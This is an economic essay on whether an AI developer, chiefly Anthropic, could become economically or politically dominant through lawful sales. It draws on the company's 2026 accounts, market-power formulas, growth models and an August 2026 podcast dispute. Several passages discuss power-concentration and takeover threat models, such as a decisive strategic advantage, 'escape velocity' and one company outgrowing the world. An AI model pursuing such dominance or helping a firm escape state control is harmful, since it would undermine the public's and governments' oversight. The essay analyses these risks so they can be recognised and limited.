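# Can an AI company become dominant by selling AI? Imitation, regulation, taxation and nationalisation as limits

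## What it would mean for an AI company to be dominant

AI companies sell the use of large AI models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and other data and can then write, code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. The business is young and has grown very fast. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's stock-market filing. Such growth raises the question of whether a company could come to dominate an economy, or even a state, merely by selling something that everybody wants to buy. The question was debated publicly in August 2026, in a dispute over whether only one AI company might survive. It is hard to answer partly because "dominate" can mean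 several things.

### Market share, economic dominance and political dominance

Dominance most commonly means a large market share, with one firm making most of the sales of some product. A large share often, but not always, brings market power, the ability to hold prices above cost for a sustained period without losing most customers. A firm with 90% of a market has little market power if a rival could enter next month at the same cost.

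Economic dominance is a much stronger condition. A company is economically dominant when it controls so large a share of output, or of essential inputs, that no group of rivals can match it. Being the largest company is not enough, because its rivals may be much larger combined. A company that produces a modest share of output could still be dominant if it controlled something every other producer needs, as a sole supplier of electricity would.

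A company is politically dominant if the state can no longer make it obey the law. Such a company could ignore a court order or refuse to pay a tax bill, and the state would be unable to force it to comply. Lobbying and campaign donations, however effective, fall short of this, though they may help a company get there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more extreme position, a "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

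De Beers, the South African diamond company, shows that a company can have great market power without meeting the other conditions. For much of the twentieth century it sold about four-fifths or more of the world's rough diamonds and kept the price up by stockpiling stones. But diamonds were a tiny share of world output, and most of the economy could have carried on without them. De Beers was also still subject to the law, and in 2004 it pleaded guilty in an American court to fixing the price of industrial diamonds and paid a $10 million fine.

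Economic dominance does not necessarily bring political dominance. Governments routinely give orders to the companies that run their power grids, for example. A company could also intimidate a small, poor state while remaining a small part of the world economy, so it matters which economy and which state one means.

### What a model developer sells and buys

A model developer sits in the middle of a chain of firms. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use, while Google designs its own, called TPUs. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing capacity, or "compute". Model developers need compute to train a model and then to run it for customers. Application companies then build products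 such as coding assistants or legal research tools around somebody else's model and pay the developer for each use.

Some companies work in more than one of these layers, and Google works in nearly all of them. Anthropic sells its own applications, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so it competes with some of the companies that buy its models.

AI developers charge by subscription or by usage. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee. A company that builds a model into its own software pays for access through a programming interface, at a price per unit of text that goes in and comes out. Agents, which are models that work through long tasks step by step and use other software, are sold both ways. Anthropic has told investors that its agents use more compute than its other products, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Agents therefore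 add to costs as well as to sales. According to the same report, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding twelve months, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million.

Compute is by far the developer's largest purchase. On Parekh's reading of the accounts, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, the ratio rose to 58 percent of revenue, or about $9.9 billion, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that about $5.0 billion of third-quarter compute came under short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than multi-year ones.

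Anthropic has owned very little of the equipment it runs on. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It has now begun to buy some chips itself and to equip data centres that others operate. It mostly pays for energy through the price of rented capacity, though EconoTimes reports that it will bear the fuel costs of some planned gas-powered data centres directly. Staff are another large expense, and part of their pay is in stock.

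### The accounts at the end of 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. An American company must first register a public share sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission in a document called an S-1. Anthropic amended its S-1 repeatedly between late October and mid-November, so press figures from those weeks vary with the version. For example, investors had earlier seen third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, while the amended filing gives $16.956 billion.

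Anthropic's most quoted figure is its run-rate revenue, about $81 billion at 31 October 2026. Run-rate revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so it is not money the company has already earned. Anthropic annualises usage charges from the latest 28 days and subscription charges from a month. Four times the third quarter's actual revenue would be $68 billion, and the gap between the two figures reflects how quickly sales were growing.

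Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on what one counts. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it also booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge for the rise in value of the company's convertible notes. Price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters. They are better evidence about market power than the net loss, because a company that could set its prices freely would have had less reason to reduce them.

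Alongside this revenue, Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion in an earlier amendment. Nearly all of this is for compute and the infrastructure around it. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

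These contracts secure a scarce input for years ahead, which is one conceivable way to achieve economic dominance. But some of them oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and the payments due within a year are already close to its entire run-rate revenue. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company that buys too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much may not have enough revenue to cover the bill. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects.

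Investors are betting on something much better than the tenth percentile. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion. (The $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) leaves out 147 million shares that the underwriters exercised an option to buy.) On the first day of trading, the price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, but the shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion.

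OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has not yet listed its shares, and Parekh expects it to do so in 2027. Until it publishes its own filing, outsiders know its revenue and losses only from press reports, which are harder to check than Anthropic's accounts.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue is still smaller than the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft or Meta. Each of the four has told investors it plans to spend more than $100 billion, and some of them both supply Anthropic's compute and compete with it.

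### Why revenue is the wrong yardstick

Comparing Anthropic's $81 billion in revenue with a country's gross domestic product doesn't show that Anthropic is the size of a small country, because adding up revenues counts the same money several times. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100. At the third quarter's ratio, Anthropic spends $58 of it on compute, and the cloud company might pay a chip designer $35 of that. The three suppliers have combined revenue of $193, although the bank bought only $100 worth of AI.

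Statisticians who calculate GDP avoid the problem by counting value added, which is revenue minus purchases from other firms. In the example, Anthropic adds $42, the cloud company $23 and the chip designer $35 (if we ignore the designer's own purchases), which again sums to $100. Value added is also a better measure of a company's weight than revenue, because it is what remains to pay staff, lenders, owners and the tax authorities after the rest has gone to other firms.

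Anthropic's third-quarter revenue less compute and infrastructure is roughly $7 billion, or $28 billion a year. If the same ratio held for the October run-rate, the result would be $34 billion. The true number is probably lower, since the company buys other things too. It also counts sales through cloud companies' marketplaces gross, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read*, so its revenue includes the cut that the marketplace keeps. But national accountants treat software that a firm develops for its own use as investment, so they would credit Anthropic with some output for the models it trains, which would raise the figure.

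World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and Anthropic's value added is less than 0.03 percent of that. It would cover about half a percent of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion a year. To produce a tenth of today's world output, Anthropic would have to grow at least 350-fold.

No developer of AI models is close to economic dominance by share of output. However, a company could control an essential input with a far smaller share, and these ratios would give little warning of it. The ratios also describe only one point in time for a company whose third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year before.

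### The question, and what stands in the way

The question is whether a company could become economically or politically dominant by selling AI lawfully. In this scenario, customers pay because the product is worth the price to them, the AI systems do what their owners want, and there is no coup or war. The possibility is worrying because a politically dominant company could, by definition, break the law and get away with it, even if it had obeyed the law while becoming dominant.

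It also matters who would control a dominant AI company, and it need not be the shareholders. According to the cover of Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an entity belonging to its seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the board. An investor who bought every share on offer would not control either the entity or the trust.

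Several things could stop a company well short of dominance. Its buyers and suppliers can bargain for much of the value that AI creates, leaving the company a modest share. Rivals can copy its methods, or train their own models on the outputs of its models, until it has nothing unique to sell. Antitrust authorities can challenge its mergers and its treatment of competitors and, in the extreme case, ask a court to break it up. Regulators can require it to get a licence or approval before releasing a model, or to serve all customers on equal terms. Governments can tax unusually high profits, or take shares in the company so that the public owns part of the gains. A state that finds these measures too slow can direct the company through contracts and orders, or take it over.

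## The case that selling AI could be enough

The argument that a company could become dominant through sales alone rests on a feedback loop in which sales pay for better AI and better AI brings in more sales. The argument has six premises.

1. Revenue buys compute.
2. Compute makes better models.
3. Better models win more revenue.
4. AI does a growing share of AI research, so the loop speeds up.
5. Companies normally stop growing because people are costly to coordinate, and copies of one AI would not be.
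6. Nobody copies, outbids, taxes or stops the leader before its lead is too large to reverse.

If all six held, the company would go on outgrowing the world economy until it produced more than everybody else combined.

### How the loop could run

Anthropic already uses its revenue to buy compute on a large scale, with some $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases. But it can buy compute only while suppliers are willing to sell, and one of them, SpaceX, owns the rival developer xAI. According to Signal/Noise's newsletter commentary *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands* (August 2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for one data centre, and either side can end the deal with ninety days' notice.

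When developers use more compute to train larger models on more data, the models' prediction errors fall along a regular curve, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. The curve flattens, so each improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before. Few companies can pay for the next step, which favours the largest. But because the curve flattens, a rival with a third of the leader's compute may have a model that is only slightly worse.

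Customers pay more for better models, up to a point. Signal/Noise cites July 2026 data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, accounted for only 6 percent of the text that customers processed with Anthropic's models and 11.4 percent of their spending on them. Most of the demand was for cheaper, weaker models, which more rivals can supply.

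Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much revenue rises when compute increases. Suppose a developer always spends the same share of revenue on compute, and let *e* be the percentage rise in revenue that follows a 1 percent rise in compute. If revenue doubles one year, compute doubles too, and revenue is then multiplied by 2 to the power *e*. If *e* is 0.8, revenue is multiplied by 1.74 the next year and 1.56 the year after, and growth fades. If *e* is 1, revenue doubles every year. If *e* is 1.2, revenue is multiplied by 2.3 and then 2.7, and growth keeps accelerating.

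AI that does AI research would raise *e*, because extra compute would then produce extra research as well as larger models. Agents can already do much of the engineering, but choosing what to investigate has been harder for them. When Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute gave agents two unpublished research questions in mid-2026, the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both resulting papers, according to Signal/Noise.

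The evidence on *e* from Anthropic's accounts is mixed. Until the middle of 2026, its revenue grew much faster than its compute bill, but between the second and third quarters the compute bill rose by nearly 80 percent and revenue by 47 percent. One quarter is weak evidence, since the company was paying extra for short-term capacity and some of the compute goes into models it has yet to sell.

### Why companies stop growing

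Even a company with excellent products usually stops growing at some point. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm expands until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market. Large organisations are expensive to run because their members have different goals and information. Managers have to monitor staff, departments fight over budgets, and employees hide bad news. These costs can grow faster than the number of employees, because the number of pairs who might need to agree on something rises from 45 among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand.

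Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer and cryptographer, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove nearly all of these costs. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If every worker in a company were an AGI that shared the chief executive's aims, the workers would have no reason to mislead one another or pursue their own careers. The advantages of size would remain. A large firm spreads its fixed costs over more sales, and some products become more useful as more people use them. When monopolies in different industries merge, they can supply each other at cost instead of each adding a markup. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

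Dai thought a state might do this first, by nationalising all its productive resources and putting them under one AGI. A company that sells AI would find it harder, because it sells much of the advantage along with the product. A carmaker that rents ten thousand copies of a model gets ten thousand workers that can coordinate about as well as the developer's own copies. To keep the advantage, the developer would have to withhold its best models and use them to enter other industries, which would lose it some of the sales that pay for its compute.

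Dai's argument is also mainly about conflicting aims. Copies of one model may agree perfectly and still all make the same mistake. They would still need land, factories, permits and customers.

### The dispute of August 2026

The idea of a single surviving company reached a wide audience on 14 August 2026, when Gavin Baker, who manages the hedge fund Atreides Management, spoke about it on the *All-In* podcast. Baker said several people he trusted, whom he did not name, had told him of a remark by Dario Amodei. As Kahn (2026) words it in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, the remark was that Anthropic could one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker said he would probably not bet on it happening.

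Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calling the claim "completely false" on the social network X. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, by 瓦砾村夫 (2026), gives the rest of his reply in Chinese translation. Douglas said that concentrated economic power was one of Anthropic's biggest worries, and that governments should not let any company have that much influence. He called AI the most competitive market in the world. He also complained that the same critics say both that Anthropic has no lasting advantage over its rivals and that it might outlast every other company.

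Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it fitted what Amodei says in public. Kahn reports that Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's head of communications, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense".

Amodei replied the next day with two long posts, in which he neither confirmed nor denied the remark. David Sacks, a host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, pointed out the omission. Amodei wrote that AI by its structure tends to concentrate power, and attributed this to "the extreme implications of the scaling laws" and not to regulation. He expected only limited help from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. In his view, they shift power towards whoever has the most chips.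 According to Kahn's summary, Amodei added that this is very different from a future with only one or a few companies, but the posts do not draw that distinction explicitly.

The remark is therefore hearsay, and Anthropic denies it, but the replies show that Amodei and Douglas both regard concentration as a real danger. Baker accepted that AI carries such risks too, but his preferred remedy is to have as many different AI systems in use as possible, while Amodei wants rules that bind the largest developers more tightly than smaller ones.

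### Escape velocity

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay prompted by the exchange, treats the question as a race between how fast a company (or a government) gains power and how fast everyone it threatens can recognise the danger, join forces and act. In the essay, "escape velocity" means the level of power beyond which the leader's position sustains itself. If the leader reaches that level before a strong enough coalition has formed, it is too late for the coalition to stop it.

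Speed therefore matters as much as size. The essay describes a company growing from about $10 billion of revenue in 2025 to tens of trillions in under four years, and describes the same change as much less dangerous if it takes ten years. Even reaching $10 trillion in four years would require revenue to multiply by about 5.6 every year.

The essay draws its evidence from wars. Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all expanded faster than their opponents could coordinate, then lost once their expansion slowed. Even the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side. The comparison with a company is loose, though. An invaded country knows it is under attack, whereas a company's customers buy because they expect to gain, and may see nothing to resist. On the other hand, a company's home government already has courts, tax collectors and police, while Napoleon's enemies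 had to assemble an alliance of rival monarchies.

The essay describes Meta's price-cutting and an open letter of July 2026 as the beginnings of a coalition against Anthropic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the letter, which urged the American government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But signing a letter commits a company to little, and some of the companies best placed to restrain Anthropic also profit from its success. Amazon attributed most of $53.4 billion in non-operating gains in a single quarter to its investments in Anthropic, according to Signal/Noise. That was the bulk of its net income for the quarter.

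A reader of the essay connected it to Dai's argument. Copies of one developer's AI might coordinate better with each other than with another developer's AI, just as colleagues who trust each other need fewer contracts. Two firms that used the same model could then do business more cheaply than two that used different ones. Customers would have a reason to choose the same developer even if each stayed independent. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, the market could move towards one supplier even if that supplier didn't have the best model.

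### How long it would take

A company that produces 50 percent of world output is economically dominant by output alone. The time it would need to reach that share is easy to calculate once one assumes growth rates for it and for the rest of the world. If its share of world output is *s*, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is *s*/(1 − *s*), so a share of 20 percent gives a ratio of 1 to 4 and a share of 50 percent gives 1 to 1. Each year this ratio is multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *w*), where *g* is the company's growth rate and *w* is that of the rest of the world.

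A company with a 0.05 percent share is about 1/2,000 the size of the rest of the world, so that ratio has to rise 2,000-fold for the company to reach a 50 percent share. If the company grows tenfold each year and the rest of the world grows by 3 percent, the ratio rises 9.7-fold a year and reaches 1 after about 3.3 years. The table shows how many years it takes to reach a 50 percent share from several starting points, assuming the same 3 percent growth in the rest of the world.

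| Company's growth per year | From 0.025% | From 0.05% | From 1% | From 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Threefold | 7.8 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Twofold | 12.5 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 30 percent | 36 | 33 | 20 | 4.7 |

Anthropic's value added is a little under 0.03 percent of world output, which puts it near the left-hand column. *An update on AI's most important number*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, contains a similar calculation for all frontier developers together. If their revenue kept tripling, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. Epoch AI calls this very naive and not a reasonable forecast, but uses it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the whole economy.

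Anthropic grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and faster for a few months in 2026. Its run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in mid-February, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to company figures collected in *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*, a discussion of its funding round. That is a fivefold rise in five months, which would be about fiftyfold if it continued for a year.

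Then growth slowed. The run-rate reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and $81 billion at the end of October. It was growing roughly fourfold a year from May to July and 2.4-fold a year from July to October. Quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, based on figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

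If its revenue grew 2.4-fold every year, Anthropic would need almost ten years to reach half of world output. But Benzinga reports that the company expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, or growth of about 70 percent a year from the October run-rate. At that pace it would need about 17 years.

Whether the loop has weakened depends on what caused the slowdown. If Anthropic could not get enough compute to serve its customers, its new compute contracts will eventually relieve the shortage and growth could pick up again. If competitors forced it to lower its prices, the loop is weaker, because each improvement in the models brings in less money. Anthropic has signed short-term compute contracts, which suggests a shortage, and has also cut prices, which suggests pressure from competitors.

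Extending any of these growth rates to 50 percent of world income ignores a limit, because a company that sells AI to other firms can collect at most what AI is worth in their production. Pay for all work, including physical work, is a little over half of world income. A single developer that replaced every worker on earth and charged customers the entire old wage bill would therefore only just pass 50 percent. To go much further, it would have to own factories, land and machines, or AI would have to make the economy grow in a way that raised AI's share of income.

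### Starting size

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a few years' lead in AI could give a project a decisive strategic advantage, as a lead of about thirty years might have given a country during the industrial revolution. He later called one of the key arguments flawed, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, responded to the original argument by questioning whether a growth lead is enough for something that starts out small, because the lead needed depends on the size of the leader. A group that is already most of the world needs hardly any lead, since everyone on earth except one person could always overpower that person. The worrying claim about AI is that something tiny could take over, and the history of great powers provides little evidence about that.

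The strength of this objection depends on how fast the company grows. If it starts ten times smaller, it reaches a given share of the economy about one year later if it grows tenfold annually, three and a half years later if it doubles, and ten years later if it grows by 30 percent. At ordinary growth rates, starting size largely determines whether a company can become dominant, because rivals and governments have decades to respond. Starting size hardly matters if the company can sustain the growth rates Anthropic achieved in early 2026 for several years.

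Small forces have sometimes beaten large ones. Hernán Cortés began the conquest of Mexico with a few hundred soldiers, and economic size would have been a poor guide to the result. But he used force and had help from local allies and from smallpox, which killed much of the population, so his success doesn't support the case that a company could become dominant through lawful sales.

### Trade

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has examined whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Davidson starts from the possibility that growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can invest its output in making more workers, who produce more output. Davidson uses the equation

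Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate in this equation is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and any initial lead widens.

Trade is the first obstacle. If countries trade freely, the trading bloc grows as a whole, rather than any one country in it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone gained access to the technology at once, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the US might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70 percent. An eightfold rise would take Anthropic from 0.03 percent of world output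 to about a quarter of one percent.

Superexponential growth therefore favours the rest of the world over an AI company while the company is smaller, because the larger economy grows faster. The company could still overtake the others if it had technology that they lacked, since its growth would then follow a different curve. But it makes its money by selling that technology, which helps the buyers grow too. Suppose AI raises growth in the rest of the world from 3 percent to 30 percent a year. A company that starts at 0.05 percent of world output and doubles every year then needs nearly 18 years to reach half of world output, instead of 11.5. A company that grows by 30 percent a year never increases its share.

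The leader could refuse to trade on terms that help others keep up. Davidson doubts that a country could easily do this, because its companies compete to sell abroad and buyers learn from what they buy. A single company is easier to coordinate, and he thinks it could more easily turn down sales that help its rivals. It would lose revenue by doing so, which matters most if it depends on sales to buy its compute.

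In an appendix, Davidson describes how one company might outgrow the world. It first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the available compute. (He also mentions sabotaging rivals, which would not be lawful selling.) It must then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before anyone catches up. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, which is too much for the company to simply buy, so he imagines it acquiring $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build copies of themselves. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months.

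The first $1 trillion is a large sum for a company of Anthropic's size. Its compute commitments come to nearly that much, but they are mostly for using other companies' equipment. The doubling time matters even more. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would take between eight and nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if everyone else's capital didn't grow. He later revised the essay to say that the relevant moment is after a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, and that faster doubling would then be more plausible.

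Davidson concludes that a single company could outgrow the world but probably will not. It would need the monopoly, the self-copying machines, and governments that did not intervene while it built industrial capacity that it could convert into military power.

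## How much of the value a seller of AI can keep

A company can create a lot of value and keep little of it. Suppose a model takes a minute to do work that used to take $100 of a junior lawyer's time, and the developer charges the law firm $3. At first the law firm keeps the other $97. Once competing firms buy the same model, they undercut one another and much of the saving goes to their clients. The developer also has to pay for compute out of its $3.

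The loop that could make an AI company dominant depends on the money left after all this, so a developer whose product is worth trillions of dollars to its customers could still be unable to afford its next model.

### Market power and how to measure it

The usual measure of market power is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner proposed in 1934:

L = (P − MC) / P

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, or the cost of supplying one more unit. If a task costs $1 to run and sells for $2, the index is 0.5. For an AI developer, marginal cost is mostly the cost of the compute for one more task. It excludes training costs because they stay the same however many tasks customers buy.

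How high the index can go depends on how customers respond to the price. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. A monopolist that sells one more unit gains the price P but has to lower its price slightly on everything it sells, which costs it P/*e*. Its profit is highest when the net gain equals the marginal cost MC, the cost of the extra unit, so P − P/*e* = MC. Rearranging gives L = (P − MC)/P = 1/*e*.

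In Cournot competition, several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to supply while taking its rivals' quantities as given. When a firm with market share *s* sells more and pushes the price down, it bears only a fraction *s* of the revenue lost to the lower price, and its rivals bear the rest. So P − *s*P/*e* = MC, and L = *s*/*e*.

A third possibility is that one leader sets the price and a fringe of small suppliers sells as much as is profitable at that price. If the leader raises the price by 1 percent, customers buy *e* percent less in total, and the fringe, whose market share is 1 − *s*, sells *f* percent more. The leader's sales therefore fall by *e* + (1 − *s*)*f* percent of the market, or (*e* + (1 − *s*)*f*)/*s* percent of its own sales. This is the elasticity that the leader faces, so L = *s*/(*e* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

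The table compares the three cases for *e* = 2, *s* = 0.4 and *f* = 3.

| Seller | Lerner index | Price if marginal cost is $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 0.50 | $2.00 |
| Firm with a 40 percent share, Cournot competition | 0.20 | $1.25 |
| Leader with a 40 percent share, facing a fringe | 0.105 | $1.12 |

A large market share is therefore weak evidence of market power if smaller rivals can expand. The economist John Mayo and colleagues applied the fringe formula to AT&T's long-distance telephone business after the company's 1984 break-up. They concluded that AT&T lacked significant market power, although it was still the largest carrier. Small AI developers can't expand quickly while chips are scarce. If *f* is zero, the leader's index returns to 0.20. It should fall again as new data centres open.

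Dario Amodei expects something close to the Cournot case. In early 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that AI would probably have three or four large sellers, as cloud computing does, because entry is expensive. He expected their margins to be modest but above zero. With *e* at 2, three equal firms would each have an index of 0.17, and four would each have 0.125. The Cournot assumption is reasonable as long as developers have to buy compute in advance and can sell only as much as that compute can run. If they all bought too much, each would have idle chips and a reason to cut its price towards the running cost. Even two sellers of similar models could then compete most of the margin away.

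A high index doesn't guarantee a profit. In a simplified example, Amodei imagined a developer that spends $50 billion on compute to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and another $50 billion on compute for training. Its index is about 0.67, and it makes $50 billion before staff and other costs. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, when its compute bill was 58 percent of its revenue. If half of that compute served customers, its index was about 0.7. The true index was probably lower, because company accounts omit one cost of serving customers. When capacity is full, serving one more customer means turning another away or taking chips from research.

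### The price of a better model

These formulas assume that every firm sells the same thing. Suppose instead that the leader's model is worth $10 to a customer for each task, a rival's model is worth $8, and both cost $1 to run. The rival can lower its price to $1 without losing money on each task, which would leave the customer $7 better off. To match that offer, the leader can charge at most $3. The leader then keeps $2 of the $9 of value it creates per task ($10 less the $1 running cost), and the customer gets the other $7.

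The leader's Lerner index is 0.67 here, higher than the monopolist's in the table, although the leader keeps only 22 percent of the value. The index depends only on price and cost, not on how much more the customer would have paid.

If the rival improves until its model is worth $9.50, the leader's margin falls from $2 to 50 cents, even though its own model is as good as before. But if the rival's model can't do the task at all, the leader can charge up to $10. The most profitable tasks are therefore those that only one company's model can do. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law review essay by a philosopher and a law professor, argues that a seller could charge monopoly prices only for work that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do and no open-weight model could.

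Patel drew a harsher conclusion when he interviewed Amodei. He argued that a developer that earns money only by being ahead has to keep improving forever, and that its profits disappear once progress stops. Amodei disagreed, saying that cloud companies sell very similar services and still make money, and that models differ more than clouds do. Some customers prefer one model's style or the way it writes code, and they won't all leave when another developer is slightly cheaper. These differences protect every developer's margins but also make it harder for one developer to take the whole market.

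### What innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation in American non-farm business between 1948 and 2001. He reasoned that if innovators kept the gains, prices would fall by less than costs, and profits would rise when productivity grew quickly. He compared profits with productivity growth and found that nearly all the savings had gone to buyers. He also estimated that an innovator starts with about 7 percent of the gain, and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as others catch up.

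A simplified calculation shows how an initial share of 7 percent becomes about 2 percent of the total value. If an innovation saves $1 a year forever, the saving is worth 1/*r* today at a discount rate of *r*. The innovator's part starts at a fraction *a* of the saving and shrinks at a rate *d*, so it is worth *a*/(*r* + *d*). Dividing the second value by the first gives the innovator's share of the total, *ar*/(*r* + *d*). With *a* at 7 percent, *d* at 20 percent and *r* at 10 percent, the share is 2.3 percent.

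The AI company with the $10 model starts by keeping 22 percent of the value, about three times Nordhaus's figure. But if its lead halves every six months, *d* is about 1.4 and its share of the lifetime value is 1.5 percent. If the lead halves every five years, the share is 9 percent.

An AI developer could keep a larger or smaller share of the value it creates than Nordhaus's average. The average includes many improvements that nobody could patent or keep secret, whereas an AI developer rents out its model without handing it over. The developer may also be able to release a better model before its rivals catch up with the last, and it could use its models to run businesses of its own and keep their profits. However, customers can often switch to another model far more easily than a factory can replace its machines, which could reduce the developer's share.

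If a company kept only 2 percent of the value it created, it would not become economically dominant by share of output, however much value it created. If AI doubled world output from $120 trillion to $240 trillion a year, 2 percent of the gain would be $2.4 trillion, or 1 percent of the new total, and all AI innovators would have to share it. Their value added would be larger because it includes wages. Even so, $2.4 trillion is about a third of what the US federal government spends in a year, and that much money could buy a great deal of political influence.

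### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A seller of AI keeps more of the value when nobody can afford to compete with it. This can happen in a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, and warned that the monopoly could spread to the products other companies build on them.

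Their main reason is that training is expensive and running a model is cheap. If training costs $10 billion and each task costs $1 to run, one developer can do 10 billion tasks for $20 billion. Two developers that each train a model and split the tasks would spend $30 billion in total. The web version of the paper, Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, also says that a single company can produce several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can.

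The cost of entry has also been rising. AI developers have increased the compute they put into frontier models about 4.1-fold a year over fifteen years, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking article *Neural network effects scaling and market structure in artificial intelligence*. Good training data and skilled researchers are scarce too. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman add that the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which helps it improve the model and attract still more users.

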